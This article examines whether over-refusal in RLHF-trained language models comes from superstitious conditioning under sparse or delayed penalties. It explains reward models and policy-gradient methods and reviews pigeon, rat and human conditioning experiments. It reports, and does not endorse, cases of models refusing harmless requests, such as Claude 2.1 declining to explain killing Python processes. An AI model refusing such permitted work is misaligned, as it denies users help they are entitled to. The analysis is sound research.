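# Superstitious conditioning from sparse penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

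## How human feedback penalises a language model, and what over-refusal is

Over-refusal is a fault in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuses a harmless request or answers it evasively. In the best-known case, from 2023, a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to "kill" all the Python processes on a server, which means forcing every running program written in the Python language to stop. The model replied that it "should not provide recommendations about harming processes or systems". Nathan Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on training with human feedback, reproduces the exchange beside a similar one in which Meta's Llama 2 classed Linux processes among living beings.

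Neither company can have wanted a model that protects software from its owner, and superstitious conditioning is one proposed explanation of how training produced one. In psychology, the term means learning from a coincidence, as when a pigeon repeats whatever it was doing just before food happened to arrive. Applied to language models, the idea is that penalties for harmful answers are rare or come late, so the model learns to associate refusal with harmless features that happened to be in the requests.

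The Python example is old, but it is still useful because nobody disputes that the request is harmless. In a lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert attributes such refusals to an overly cautious period of development and notes that the story faded very fast. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the *XSTest* benchmark from requests of this kind, contrasting "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the benchmark as saturated.

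### From written refusals to a reward model

A language model begins as a predictor of text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Developers then continue the training on requests paired with exemplary answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For safety, many of the pairs join a harmful request to a written refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give the typical loss, the quantity that training drives down:

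$$L(\theta) = \frac{-\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_N \mid x_N)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_1$ the first request, $y_1$ the refusal paired with it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. Lowering $L$ makes the refusals more probable after their requests. Developers usually add harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the mixture as $\alpha$ times the loss on refusals plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the loss on helpful answers, so at $\alpha = 1$ the model trains on refusals alone. At this stage the model learns by imitating the answers in the pairs, without penalties on answers it has given. Only the choice of pairs indicates which requests call for a refusal.

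Penalties enter training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's own outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and a response and outputs one number.

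The link between that number and the comparisons is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two responses to the request $x$, and $r$ is the reward model's score, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ until the formula assigns high probability to the labellers' actual choices. Those choices are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. After training, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A negative score from this reward model therefore marks an answer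 as worse than the average human-written one, but not necessarily as forbidden.

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi$, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). Despite its name it has nothing to do with harmful answers. It keeps the policy near its starting point, and one reason for wanting this, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is that the policy's outputs should stay close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. The term probably has a side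 effect too. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model to refuse harmless requests, the KL penalty resists the correction.

Some developers use other methods. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles.

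### How a penalty changes the model

Reinforcement learning algorithms for language models mostly elaborate one line, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, A(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and the sum runs over the tokens $y_t$ of the response. The advantage $A$ is how much better or worse the sampled response scored than a baseline $b$. The update makes the response's tokens more probable after that request if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

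In this setting, a penalty is a negative advantage, which means that a response scored below the baseline. An acceptable answer can therefore be penalised if the baseline is higher than its score, and a refusal can become more likely even if nobody praised it, as long as the alternatives scored worse.

Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets it from a value model trained to predict the response's score from the request and the text so far. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes initialising the value model from the reward model, then training it alongside the policy. Since the prediction changes from token to token, so can the advantage. If the expected score drops sharply at the sentence where a medical answer turns to lethal doses, a good value model will concentrate the penalty on that sentence.

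Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples several responses to the same request, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which applies equally to every token in it. If seven responses out of eight score 1 and the eighth scores −5, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4 each. A score of −50 would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update.

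Both algorithms usually start from one score for a whole response. Ouyang and colleagues describe the set-up as a bandit problem, in which the policy receives a prompt, responds and gets a reward, and the episode ends. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the reward model assigns its score to the last token. The score covers the whole response because labellers ranked complete responses and never marked which phrase made one rank lower.

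Suppose a user politely asks for a Python script that copies a flatmate's private messages. The model writes the script, and the reward model gives it a low score. The request was polite, mentioned Python and involved spying, but the single score doesn't show which of these features led to the penalty. Working out which circumstances or actions a reward or penalty should be attributed to is called the credit assignment problem. The update makes that answer less likely after that request, and how far the change carries over to other requests depends on how similarly the network represents the requests.

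Sparse penalties, where only a small share of training examples receive negative feedback, could make credit assignment harder. (Reinforcement learning researchers also call a reward sparse when it comes at only a few steps within an episode.) How sparse the penalties for harm are depends on the prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues had labellers flag outputs for violent content, harmful advice and similar faults, the flags were too rare in ordinary customer traffic to show significant differences between models. Developers can make penalties as common as they want by deliberately collecting harmful requests.

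A delayed penalty is negative feedback that arrives many tokens, steps or turns after the behaviour that caused it. A one-sentence refusal receives its score almost immediately, but a long answer may go wrong in its first line and receive its score several hundred tokens later. The gap can be far longer for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. This delay is measured by position in the record rather than by clock time. Unlike an animal waiting for food, the algorithm has the whole response available when it computes the update.

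### What counts as over-refusal

Chen and colleagues define over-refusal as the refusal of requests that are harmless "but superficially risky". In its report on its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic uses the term for any refusal to respond to a benign prompt. The broader definition is needed here because a model could superstitiously learn to refuse prompts with a feature that does not look risky, and a test made up of prompts with alarming words would miss those refusals.

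Over-refusal includes evasion as well as outright refusal. Röttger and colleagues class a response as a full refusal if the model declines, even if it then suggests something else, and as a partial refusal if it mixes declining with answering. For example, when asked for good ways to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 first declined to promote harmful activities and then listed some pastimes.

Whether a request is harmless can be a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of a question about how much energy is needed to ignite a firework display, which might come from a hobbyist or from somebody building explosives. For questions like this, a measured rate of over-refusal depends partly on which requests the test's designers counted as harmless. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training centred on refusal towards training centred on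 the safety of the output.

The source of a refusal matters at least as much. In a trained refusal, the model generates the words itself, because of its parameters. In a classifier block, a separate program inspects the request or the response and intervenes. When the classifiers around Fable 5 flag a request, a different model, Opus 4.8, takes over. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's promise that users will see every switch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no switch.

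Refusals by the model itself and blocks by its classifiers can change independently. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal in the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 model itself, in the areas its usage policy covers. For the later Fable 5.1, it expects its classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses out of caution. Anthropic retrained the classifier to reduce blocks on harmless biology questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

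From the outside, a block by a safety classifier is easy to mistake for a refusal by the model itself. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code. They attribute this pattern to how users access the model rather than to its weights. That explanation is plausible, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because a trained model can also settle into a stock reply. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without safety classifiers. It tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, so the refusal rates it reports for them may include blocks.

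System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's words, can also cause refusals. Lambert warns that the Python and Linux refusals partly reflect such instructions, and in Röttger and colleagues' tests Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14% without its original system prompt. The best evidence about what training did to a model therefore comes from running it without a system prompt or a separate classifier. If a classifier blocks a harmless question, that is no evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model a superstition.

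### The hypothesis and its rivals

Under the superstition hypothesis, a model trained with sparse or delayed penalties for harmful answers will refuse harmless requests more often when they contain a feature that happened to accompany those penalties. These extra refusals should become less common as the penalised examples grow more numerous and varied, or as the feedback comes sooner. An experimenter could test this by adding an innocuous feature, such as an opening "good morning", to a few penalised requests at random, training the model, and comparing its responses to harmless requests with and without the greeting. No published study appears to have done this with a language model.

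The greeting in that experiment is a chance cue, meaning a harmless feature that accompanied the penalties only because there were few of them. The word "kill" is a correlated cue, because it is more common in harmful requests. A model that refuses requests containing it has learned a real pattern but applied it too widely, so the Python refusal may not be a superstition.

Over-refusal has three competing explanations. According to the superstition hypothesis, scarce or late penalties lead the model to associate refusal with harmless features that happened to be present. Labellers and reward models may instead score caution above helpfulness, in which case the model has learned what the feedback rewarded. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that refusal spreads from harmful requests to harmless ones that the network represents in a similar way, whichever training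 method taught the model to refuse.

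## What experiments on animals and people found about superstition

Psychologists have studied learning from coincidence since the 1940s, mostly in experiments that give food to hungry pigeons. The superstition hypothesis assumes that a learner can learn something lasting from a coincidence, and that it learns more from coincidences when feedback is rare. The experiments give the first assumption some support, though less than textbooks often suggest. On the second, rare food and rare harm seem to have opposite effects on how much is learned from coincidences.

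### Rituals in hungry pigeons

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described the best-known experiment in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* in 1948. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. When food came every 15 seconds, six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner had not noticed these habits before the regular feeding began.

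He explained the rituals by operant conditioning, in which a reward makes the behaviour before it more frequent. A bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears, so it turns more often. It is then more likely to be turning the next time, and the second meal strengthens the habit further. Psychologists call it adventitious reinforcement when a reward strengthens behaviour that it followed only by coincidence.

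Skinner found that feeding pigeons every 15 seconds was very effective at producing superstitious behaviour, and feeding them every minute was much less so. He gave two reasons. Two seconds after eating, a pigeon is nearly always close to the hopper and doing one of a few things, but after ten seconds it may be anywhere in the cage. An early second meal is therefore more likely to arrive while the bird is repeating what it did before the first. A long interval also gives the bird time to perform the ritual repeatedly without food, which weakens the behaviour, a process called extinction.

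This result fits poorly with the superstition hypothesis, because the sparser reward produced fewer superstitions. Skinner's point about extinction probably applies to language models too. If "good morning" opens a few penalised requests and thousands of unpenalised ones, the unpenalised ones should weaken any link between the greeting and the penalty.

Once a ritual existed, however, infrequent food could maintain it. Skinner lengthened the interval between feedings to two minutes for one bird and saw no weakening. Another bird was fed once a minute for many hours, and its sharp turn of the head slowly became a hop from one foot to the other, which Skinner recorded with a contact under the floor. When he turned off the timed feeder, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Regular feeding then brought the hop back. After Skinner extinguished the hop a second time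 and turned the feeder back on, the bird began walking about the cage instead and never hopped again.

Delay can also produce rituals. *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) reviews the early evidence. If food arrives some time after the act that earned it, whatever the animal does in the meantime is closer in time to the food and so is strengthened more. In 1953 C. B. Ferster gradually lengthened the delay between a response and its reward to 60 seconds, and the animals responded as fast as before. Ferster thought they had filled the delay with a ritual. At delays of one to five seconds, the same act tends to come just before the food each time, so it becomes a habit and survives as the delay grows. If the delay is 60 seconds from the start, the animal has time for so many different acts that none of them precedes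 food often enough to be strengthened. By analogy, a delayed penalty could become associated with something that came between the offence and the penalty, but only if the same thing came between them repeatedly.

### A light that meant nothing

Skinner's pigeons acquired accidental behaviour. But developers deliberately train models to refuse, so in a superstitious refusal, only the cue that triggers it would be coincidental.

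W. H. Morse and Skinner reported a superstition of this kind in 1957, in an experiment that Cuellar describes. They trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc for food on a variable-interval schedule. Food became available at unpredictable times, every 30 minutes on average, and the next peck delivered it. Once an hour, a blue light replaced the orange for four minutes. The timing of the light was unrelated to the timing of the food, yet the blue light came to control the pecking. In some cases the pecking rate under blue rose well above its usual level, which Morse and Skinner called a positive sensory superstition. In others it fell to a low level, which they called a negative sensory superstition.

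Their explanation was luck. For a while, food may happen to come more often under the blue light than under the orange, or less often, and a bird that is sensitive to the difference will adjust its pecking. A rough calculation shows how much room the schedule left for luck. Suppose that food falls due at random, $\lambda$ times an hour on average, and that the bird pecks steadily. The chance that $n$ hours pass without a single meal during the four-minute blue periods is

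$$P_0 = e^{-\lambda \times \frac{4}{60} \times n}$$

With two meals an hour, $P_0$ for ten hours is about 26%, so roughly one bird in four would go that long without eating under the blue light, even though the light was unrelated to food. With 60 meals an hour, $P_0$ would be $e^{-40}$, which is practically zero. Sparse feedback therefore leaves false patterns in place that plentiful feedback would soon correct. This calculation supports the superstition hypothesis more strongly than Skinner's rituals do, but no experimenter measured the effect in these birds.

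Negative superstitions also tend to sustain themselves. A bird that stops pecking under the blue light gets no food during it. Any food that becomes available in those four minutes is held until the orange light returns, when the first peck earns it. The bird's experience therefore continues to support its mistake. Other researchers call this a learning trap or the hot stove effect.

The negative sensory superstition is the closest parallel in this literature to a model refusing in response to a harmless cue. A model that always refuses requests containing a certain word never gives them a helpful answer that reinforcement learning could reward. The parallel is imperfect because the pigeon stopped pecking after the light had coincided with a lack of food, whereas the model would refuse because a cue had coincided with penalties. A refusal also receives a score, and labellers may give it a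 low one.

Cuellar repeated the experiment with changes. Two pigeons pecked a white disc for food that fell due about once a minute. Four times a session, a red light replaced the white for 30 seconds. After 15 sessions Cuellar lengthened the red light to a minute, and after another 15 shortened it again. The measure was a ratio,

$$\frac{B}{A+B}$$

where $B$ is the number of pecks during the red light and $A$ the number in an equally long period just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means no change, and zero means that the bird stopped completely.

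Both birds showed positive and negative superstitions during the 45 sessions. One kept to the same direction for several sessions, while the other often switched from one presentation to the next. This instability is to be expected on this richer schedule, because a 30-second light would coincide with half a meal on average, and the number varied a good deal by chance from one light to the next. Over 15 sessions, about 30 meals would fall due under red, so the differences would tend to even out.

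The replication supports Morse and Skinner's account of how suppression lasts better than their account of how it starts. Both birds pecked least during the first red lights, before coincidences could have accumulated. Cuellar concluded that the novelty of the light had made the birds hesitate and that accidental rewards had then maintained the hesitation. Morse and Skinner had expected short lights to produce more negative superstitions, since a short light is more likely to pass without food. But when Cuellar halved the length of the light, neither bird's behavior changed noticeably. The thesis tested only two birds, which is too few to settle the matter.

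The review *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) offers another explanation of Morse and Skinner's result. Pigeons will start to peck at a key that lights up shortly before food arrives, even if pecking it cancels the food. A chance pairing of blue light and food could therefore have raised the rate of pecking even if no peck was accidentally rewarded. This explains the positive superstitions better than the negative ones. Which explanation is right matters little for over-refusal, because in both cases a meaningless light came to influence pecking by coincidence.

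### Did chance choose the rituals?

Skinner's strongest evidence for accidental reinforcement was that the birds behaved differently from one another. If chance determines which behaviour is reinforced, each bird should develop its own ritual, but if regular food brings out what pigeons naturally do when they expect to eat, the birds should behave alike. Skinner mostly relied on watching them, and his paper contains only one set of mechanical recordings, from the hopping bird.

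In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons free food either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Each bird went through at least 72 daily sessions, and an observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behaviour second by second. The behaviour settled into a regular order. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped, pecked the floor or moved along the wall, and these interim activities varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, the birds pecked at the wall that held the hopper. The one exception was a bird that kept its head in the hopper opening under the irregular schedule, but it also changed to pecking after a switch to fixed intervals.

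One finding is especially hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, so food followed this behaviour more often than any other. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it, but pecking abruptly replaced it. In one bird, this happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, although the bird had not pecked at all before. Staddon and Simmelhag also required some birds to peck a key for food, and the general pattern of behaviour was much the same.

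Their distinction between early and late behaviour may explain part of what Skinner saw. He may sometimes have been describing interim activities, which differ between birds and can be more striking than the pecking that follows, particularly early in training. His hopping bird doesn't fit this explanation, because it hopped faster as the meal approached.

Fourteen years later, Timberlake and Lucas reported even more uniform results in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. In their first experiment, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds, as Skinner's had. All four tended to circle away after eating and then return to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. This behaviour appeared within the first two sessions. But the birds hardly pecked, so the results also disagreed with Staddon and Simmelhag's. Timberlake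 and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out fragments of the birds' natural search for food. When they put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the pigeons circled it much as they would when searching for food on the ground.

Timberlake and Lucas ran three further experiments that tested accidental reinforcement more directly. In one, they trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then delivered food regardless of what the birds did. The trained behaviour was frequent at first, so food should often have coincided with it and sustained it. Instead, it faded quickly, and the usual movements along the wall replaced it. In another experiment, four birds received no food for 12 sessions, by which time they stood almost still. When food returned, they resumed the same wall behaviour, whereas Skinner's bird had replaced its hop with a new behaviour.

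In the third experiment, the experimenters withheld food if a bird spent time near the hopper wall between meals. All four birds developed the wall behaviour anyway. It declined in three of them over the following days, so the rule had some influence. But an occasional coincidence should have much less influence than a rule enforced consistently.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez judge that there is little evidence that coincidences strengthen behaviour. Some of the most telling evidence they collect comes from clinics, where therapists often treat problem behaviour by giving a person attention, treats or breaks on a timer, whatever the person does. If Skinner was right, this should strengthen the problem behaviour when a reward happens to follow it, or create new rituals. Yet a meta-analysis found large reductions in problem behaviour, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez know of no applied study in which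 a patient developed a superstition during such treatment.

Laboratory studies have only occasionally produced superstitions in people. In 1987 Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers while a timer delivered rewards at fixed or variable intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. In a more recent experiment by Rey and colleagues, free rewards raised the rate of an irrelevant response in three of nine college students, but only temporarily.

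A. C. Catania and David Cutts had more success in 1963 when they gave people two buttons, only one of which ever earned a reward. Most people pressed both. A press on the useless button often came just before a rewarded press on the other, so the reward may have strengthened both responses. When Catania and Cutts imposed a delay between switching buttons and any reward, people stopped pressing the useless one. Strengthening a useless response this way is easier than building a habit entirely from accidental rewards. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that something other than reward may have prompted the extra presses.

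By the same reasoning as in the pigeon dispute, if over-refusal arose by chance, each separately trained model should have its own odd triggers, just as each pigeon should have had its own ritual. A shared cause is more likely when models from different companies refuse the same harmless requests, as Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 did with those about computer processes. Language models have no foraging instinct, but supervised fine-tuning may give them a stock refusal that many different requests can trigger.

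### Rare harm and superstitious avoidance

Most of these experiments used food, whereas the superstition hypothesis concerns penalties. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) explains why learning from harm is harder to interpret than learning from food. If a rat gets a shock for pressing a lever, it may learn that pressing causes shocks and so press less, which is punishment in the strict sense. It may also learn to fear the lever, the cage or a light that came on beforehand, and fear suppresses many kinds of behaviour. A rat that can prevent a shock by pressing may learn to press more, which is active avoidance.

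An animal can associate a shock with its own action or with its surroundings. Researchers can tell which by adding a second lever that never delivers a shock. A rat that has learned that the first lever causes shocks will keep pressing the second, but a rat that fears its surroundings will press neither. If a tone sounds between the press and the shock, the rat may associate the shock with the tone and take longer to learn that the press causes it.

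Fear contributes most to the suppression of lever pressing early in training. As the rat presses less, it spends time in the cage without shocks, its general fear fades, and the suppression narrows to the lever that causes the shocks. Over-refusal resembles the early stage. The model should withhold harmful answers, as the rat should avoid that lever, but it also withholds harmless ones. If language models learned the same way, further training that included harmless requests should narrow their refusals too.

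Some animals have shown superstitious escape. Cuellar describes experiments from the 1960s, by Bernard Migler and by J. D. Keehn and S. Chaudrey, with rats that had learned to press a lever to end a shock. The experimenters then made every shock stop by itself after a fixed time. The rats kept pressing during the shock, as though pressing still ended it, and the shock often did stop soon after a press. One of Migler's rats also pressed a spare lever that had never done anything.

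In 2003, Stanley Aeschleman and colleagues compared common bad events with rare ones. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, Aeschleman's team told some people to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Whatever people did, the computer showed the word every six seconds or every six minutes in the first experiment, and every 15 seconds or never in the second. The people trying to prevent "bad" who saw it least were the most confident that they had found a way to control it. In the first experiment, they also reported the most control.

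This is the most direct evidence in the conditioning literature that rarer bad events can make a superstition stronger. However, it rests on self-report. Aeschleman and colleagues asked people how much control they had, and a belief in control is different from a habit strengthened by accident. The instructions may also have contributed, because people told to stop a word from appearing will probably assume that it can be stopped.

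A reason why rarity might have this effect emerges from experiments on false beliefs about cause and effect, which Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review. The standard measure of whether a possible cause $C$ makes an outcome $O$ more likely is

$$\Delta p = P(O \mid C) - P(O \mid \text{not } C)$$

A useless precaution has a $\Delta p$ of zero. Suppose that harm strikes on 5 trials out of 100 whatever a person does, and that the person takes the precaution on 80 of them:

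| | Nothing bad happens | Harm strikes |
|---|---|---|
| With the precaution | 76 | 4 |
| Without the precaution | 19 | 1 |

The share of safe trials is 95% in both rows, so the precaution has no effect, but the person has taken it and stayed safe 76 times. If harm occurred on 75% of trials in both rows instead, $\Delta p$ would still be zero, but the person would have only 20 such successes to remember.

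People tend to be swayed by successes. In a typical experiment, participants play doctors and see the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, some of whom took a drug. The drug does nothing, but participants rate it as more effective when most patients recover than when few do, and also when most patients took it. The illusion is strongest when both recovery and taking the drug are common. A habitual precaution against a rare harm meets both conditions, since the person nearly always takes it and nearly always stays safe. Somebody who takes it every time can't calculate $\Delta p$, because there are no trials without the precaution to compare. Matute and colleagues mostly describe attempts to produce good outcomes, such as recovery, so applying their results to avoidance is an inference, though Aeschleman's results are consistent with it.

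The same reasoning would explain why Skinner found the opposite with food. When food is rare, a pigeon's ritual appears to fail most of the time, whereas a precaution against rare harm appears to work most of the time, because it seems to succeed whenever nothing happens. Peter Killeen instead explained superstition as a bias towards acting on doubtful causes when missing a real cause would be worse than acting on a false one.

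It is less clear that a language model would learn from uneventful trials the way people seem to. Training strengthens a refusal only if it scores above the baseline, and avoiding a penalty does not guarantee that.

### Fear of things that never did harm

Caution can also spread to things that resemble something that predicted harm. Psychologists study this in people as fear generalisation. They teach people that one shape or colour predicts an electric shock, then measure how people react to other shapes or colours that have never come with a shock.

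Uncertain shocks may widen this spread. Shaochen Zhao and colleagues (2022) followed the dangerous stimulus with a shock 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. The expectation of a shock spread more strongly to similar stimuli in the 50% and 75% groups than in the 100% group. *The Impact of Continuous and Partial Reinforcement on the Acquisition and Generalization* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result and reports a follow-up that varied the order of certain and uncertain shocks.

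Researchers analysed data from 50 healthy adults, who learned to tell a dangerous shade between green and blue from a safe one. Everyone received a shock on six of the eight occasions when the dangerous shade appeared. For one group, shocks were uncertain at first, following two of the first four appearances, and then certain, following all of the last four. The other group had the reverse order. The researchers then showed participants 11 shades and recorded how strongly they expected a shock and how much their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose.

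The order of training had no clear effect on how widely fear spread. Such an effect should have made the two groups differ more for some shades than for others, but the interaction between shade and group was far from significant for both expectations ($p = 0.82$) and skin conductance ($p = 0.84$). The group that had started with uncertain shocks sweated more overall ($p = 0.004$). Song and colleagues interpret this as stronger generalisation, but a similar rise across the shades looks more like general alertness. A weak three-way interaction ($p = 0.041$) suggests that the pattern of sweating across shades may have differed between the groups at some points in the test.

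Both groups received the same number of shocks, so the experiment doesn't show what rarer shocks would do. Zhao and colleagues varied the rate, but even at the lowest rate, they paired the dangerous stimulus with a shock half the time, far more often than a penalty that falls on one training example in a thousand.

When nothing signals a harm, people may come to fear the whole situation. In *Generalization Gradients in Cued and Contextual Pain-Related Fear*, Meulders, Vandebroek and colleagues (2013) had 58 women move a joystick. For half of them, a painful shock followed one direction of movement on 75% of trials. The other half received the same number of shocks, but during the pauses between movements. The researchers then tested eight directions without shocks and measured how hard the participants blinked at a sudden noise, because people blink harder when afraid.

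In the group with predictable pain, the blinks were weaker the less a movement resembled the painful one, but only in the first half of the test. The group with unpredictable pain showed no such gradient. These women had blinked harder than the predictable group in the pauses during training, so they had apparently come to fear the situation in general. They had little reason to fear any movement, because the pain never came with one. Similarly, a penalty that no feature of the requests predicted might make a model more cautious about all requests without creating a particular trigger.

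*Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, 2018) tested whether people will give something up to stay safe, which fear alone does not show. Participants saw flower-like shapes, some of them dangerous, and could press a button to escape any risk on that trial. The 26 people in the laboratory risked painful shocks, and the 482 online risked losing ten cents. Every five presses led to one extra shock or the loss of another ten cents, so the best strategy was to press only for the dangerous shapes.

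Some shapes closely resembled the dangerous ones but had never brought harm. People escaped from these on about 22% of trials in the laboratory and 63% online. The laboratory rate was about 18 percentage points higher than the rate for ordinary safe shapes. People gave something up to avoid these harmless shapes, much as an over-refusing model gives up a useful answer.

Part of the explanation is that people mixed up the shapes. Norbury and colleagues designed the lookalikes so that people could tell them from the dangerous shapes 75% of the time, and confusion on the other 25% of trials could account for the 22% by itself. Online participants may have found the shapes harder to distinguish, or paid less attention.

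To test whether confusion alone could explain the choices, the researchers fitted several learning models to them. The simplest model included only confusion. In the others, the value learned for one shape also spread to similar shapes, following a bell-shaped curve that fell as the shapes became less alike. The best model in both samples used one curve width for bad outcomes and another for safe ones. In the laboratory, the average width was 0.75 for bad outcomes and 0.03 for safe ones, and the online figures were similar. People therefore seem to have generalised to similar shapes much more readily from a shock than from a safe trial.

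Such an asymmetry could produce excessive caution without any superstition. People avoided the lookalikes because of what they resembled, not because the lookalikes had happened to coincide with shocks. A model could likewise be too cautious about a request to kill a Python process because it resembles a request to kill a person, however many penalties the model had received.

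## The view that penalties attach to harmless cues

The people who avoided harmless lookalike shapes were reacting to overall resemblance. A language model might instead learn to refuse because of one part of a request, such as the word "kill", if that part was present whenever training penalised a harmful answer.

Xue and colleagues give the fullest account of how this could happen. In their example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Creating a video and the phrase "Can you help me" are both harmless, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal. They call the harmless remainder of such a request a refusal trigger, and argue that the model learns to refuse it along with the harmful part. To extract the triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests, removing only the harm. A request for how to break into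 a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for how to get into the cabinet legally. The rewritten request keeps most of the original's meaning, so a model might refuse it because of a single phrase or because of the overall resemblance.

Röttger and colleagues trace the fault to individual words and phrases, and call it lexical overfitting. In their tests, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, and its refusal included the phrase "whether in a video game or in real life". The model had evidently detected the game context and still refused, which suggests that it gave that context too little weight relative to the alarming word. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe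 contexts in Meta's safety training data. They could not check this because Meta has not published the data.

Lambert also attributes the refusals of 2023 to "over-attribution of individual words", but blames the developers' choice of data rather than RLHF as a method.

None of these accounts depends on penalties being scarce. The closest published argument for that part of the hypothesis is an essay by Oks (2026), *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*. Early farmers in Mesoamerica soaked maize in an alkaline solution, which prevented a deadly disease, and also blew on it before cooking, which did nothing. They could not tell which step worked, so they copied both. Oks argues that the later stages of training put language models in the same position, because those stages provide few scores, each covering a whole output. The essay is about odd habits in general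 and does not discuss refusals.

The word "superstition" appears in research on agents that learn to play video games, but nobody seems to use it for this fault in language models. In *Superstition in the Network* (2019), an agent invested money with a banker, wandered off, and happened to be in a particular spot when the payout arrived. From then on it waited in that spot, although its position had no effect on the payout. The paper compares this behavior with that of Skinner's pigeons.

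### Credit over time and credit over cues

The game-playing agent went wrong because the payout came long after the investment, and learning credited something the agent had done in between. This is a failure of credit over time. For a language model, credit over time means working out which tokens or turns of its output led to a score, while credit over cues means working out which features of the request should change its behavior.

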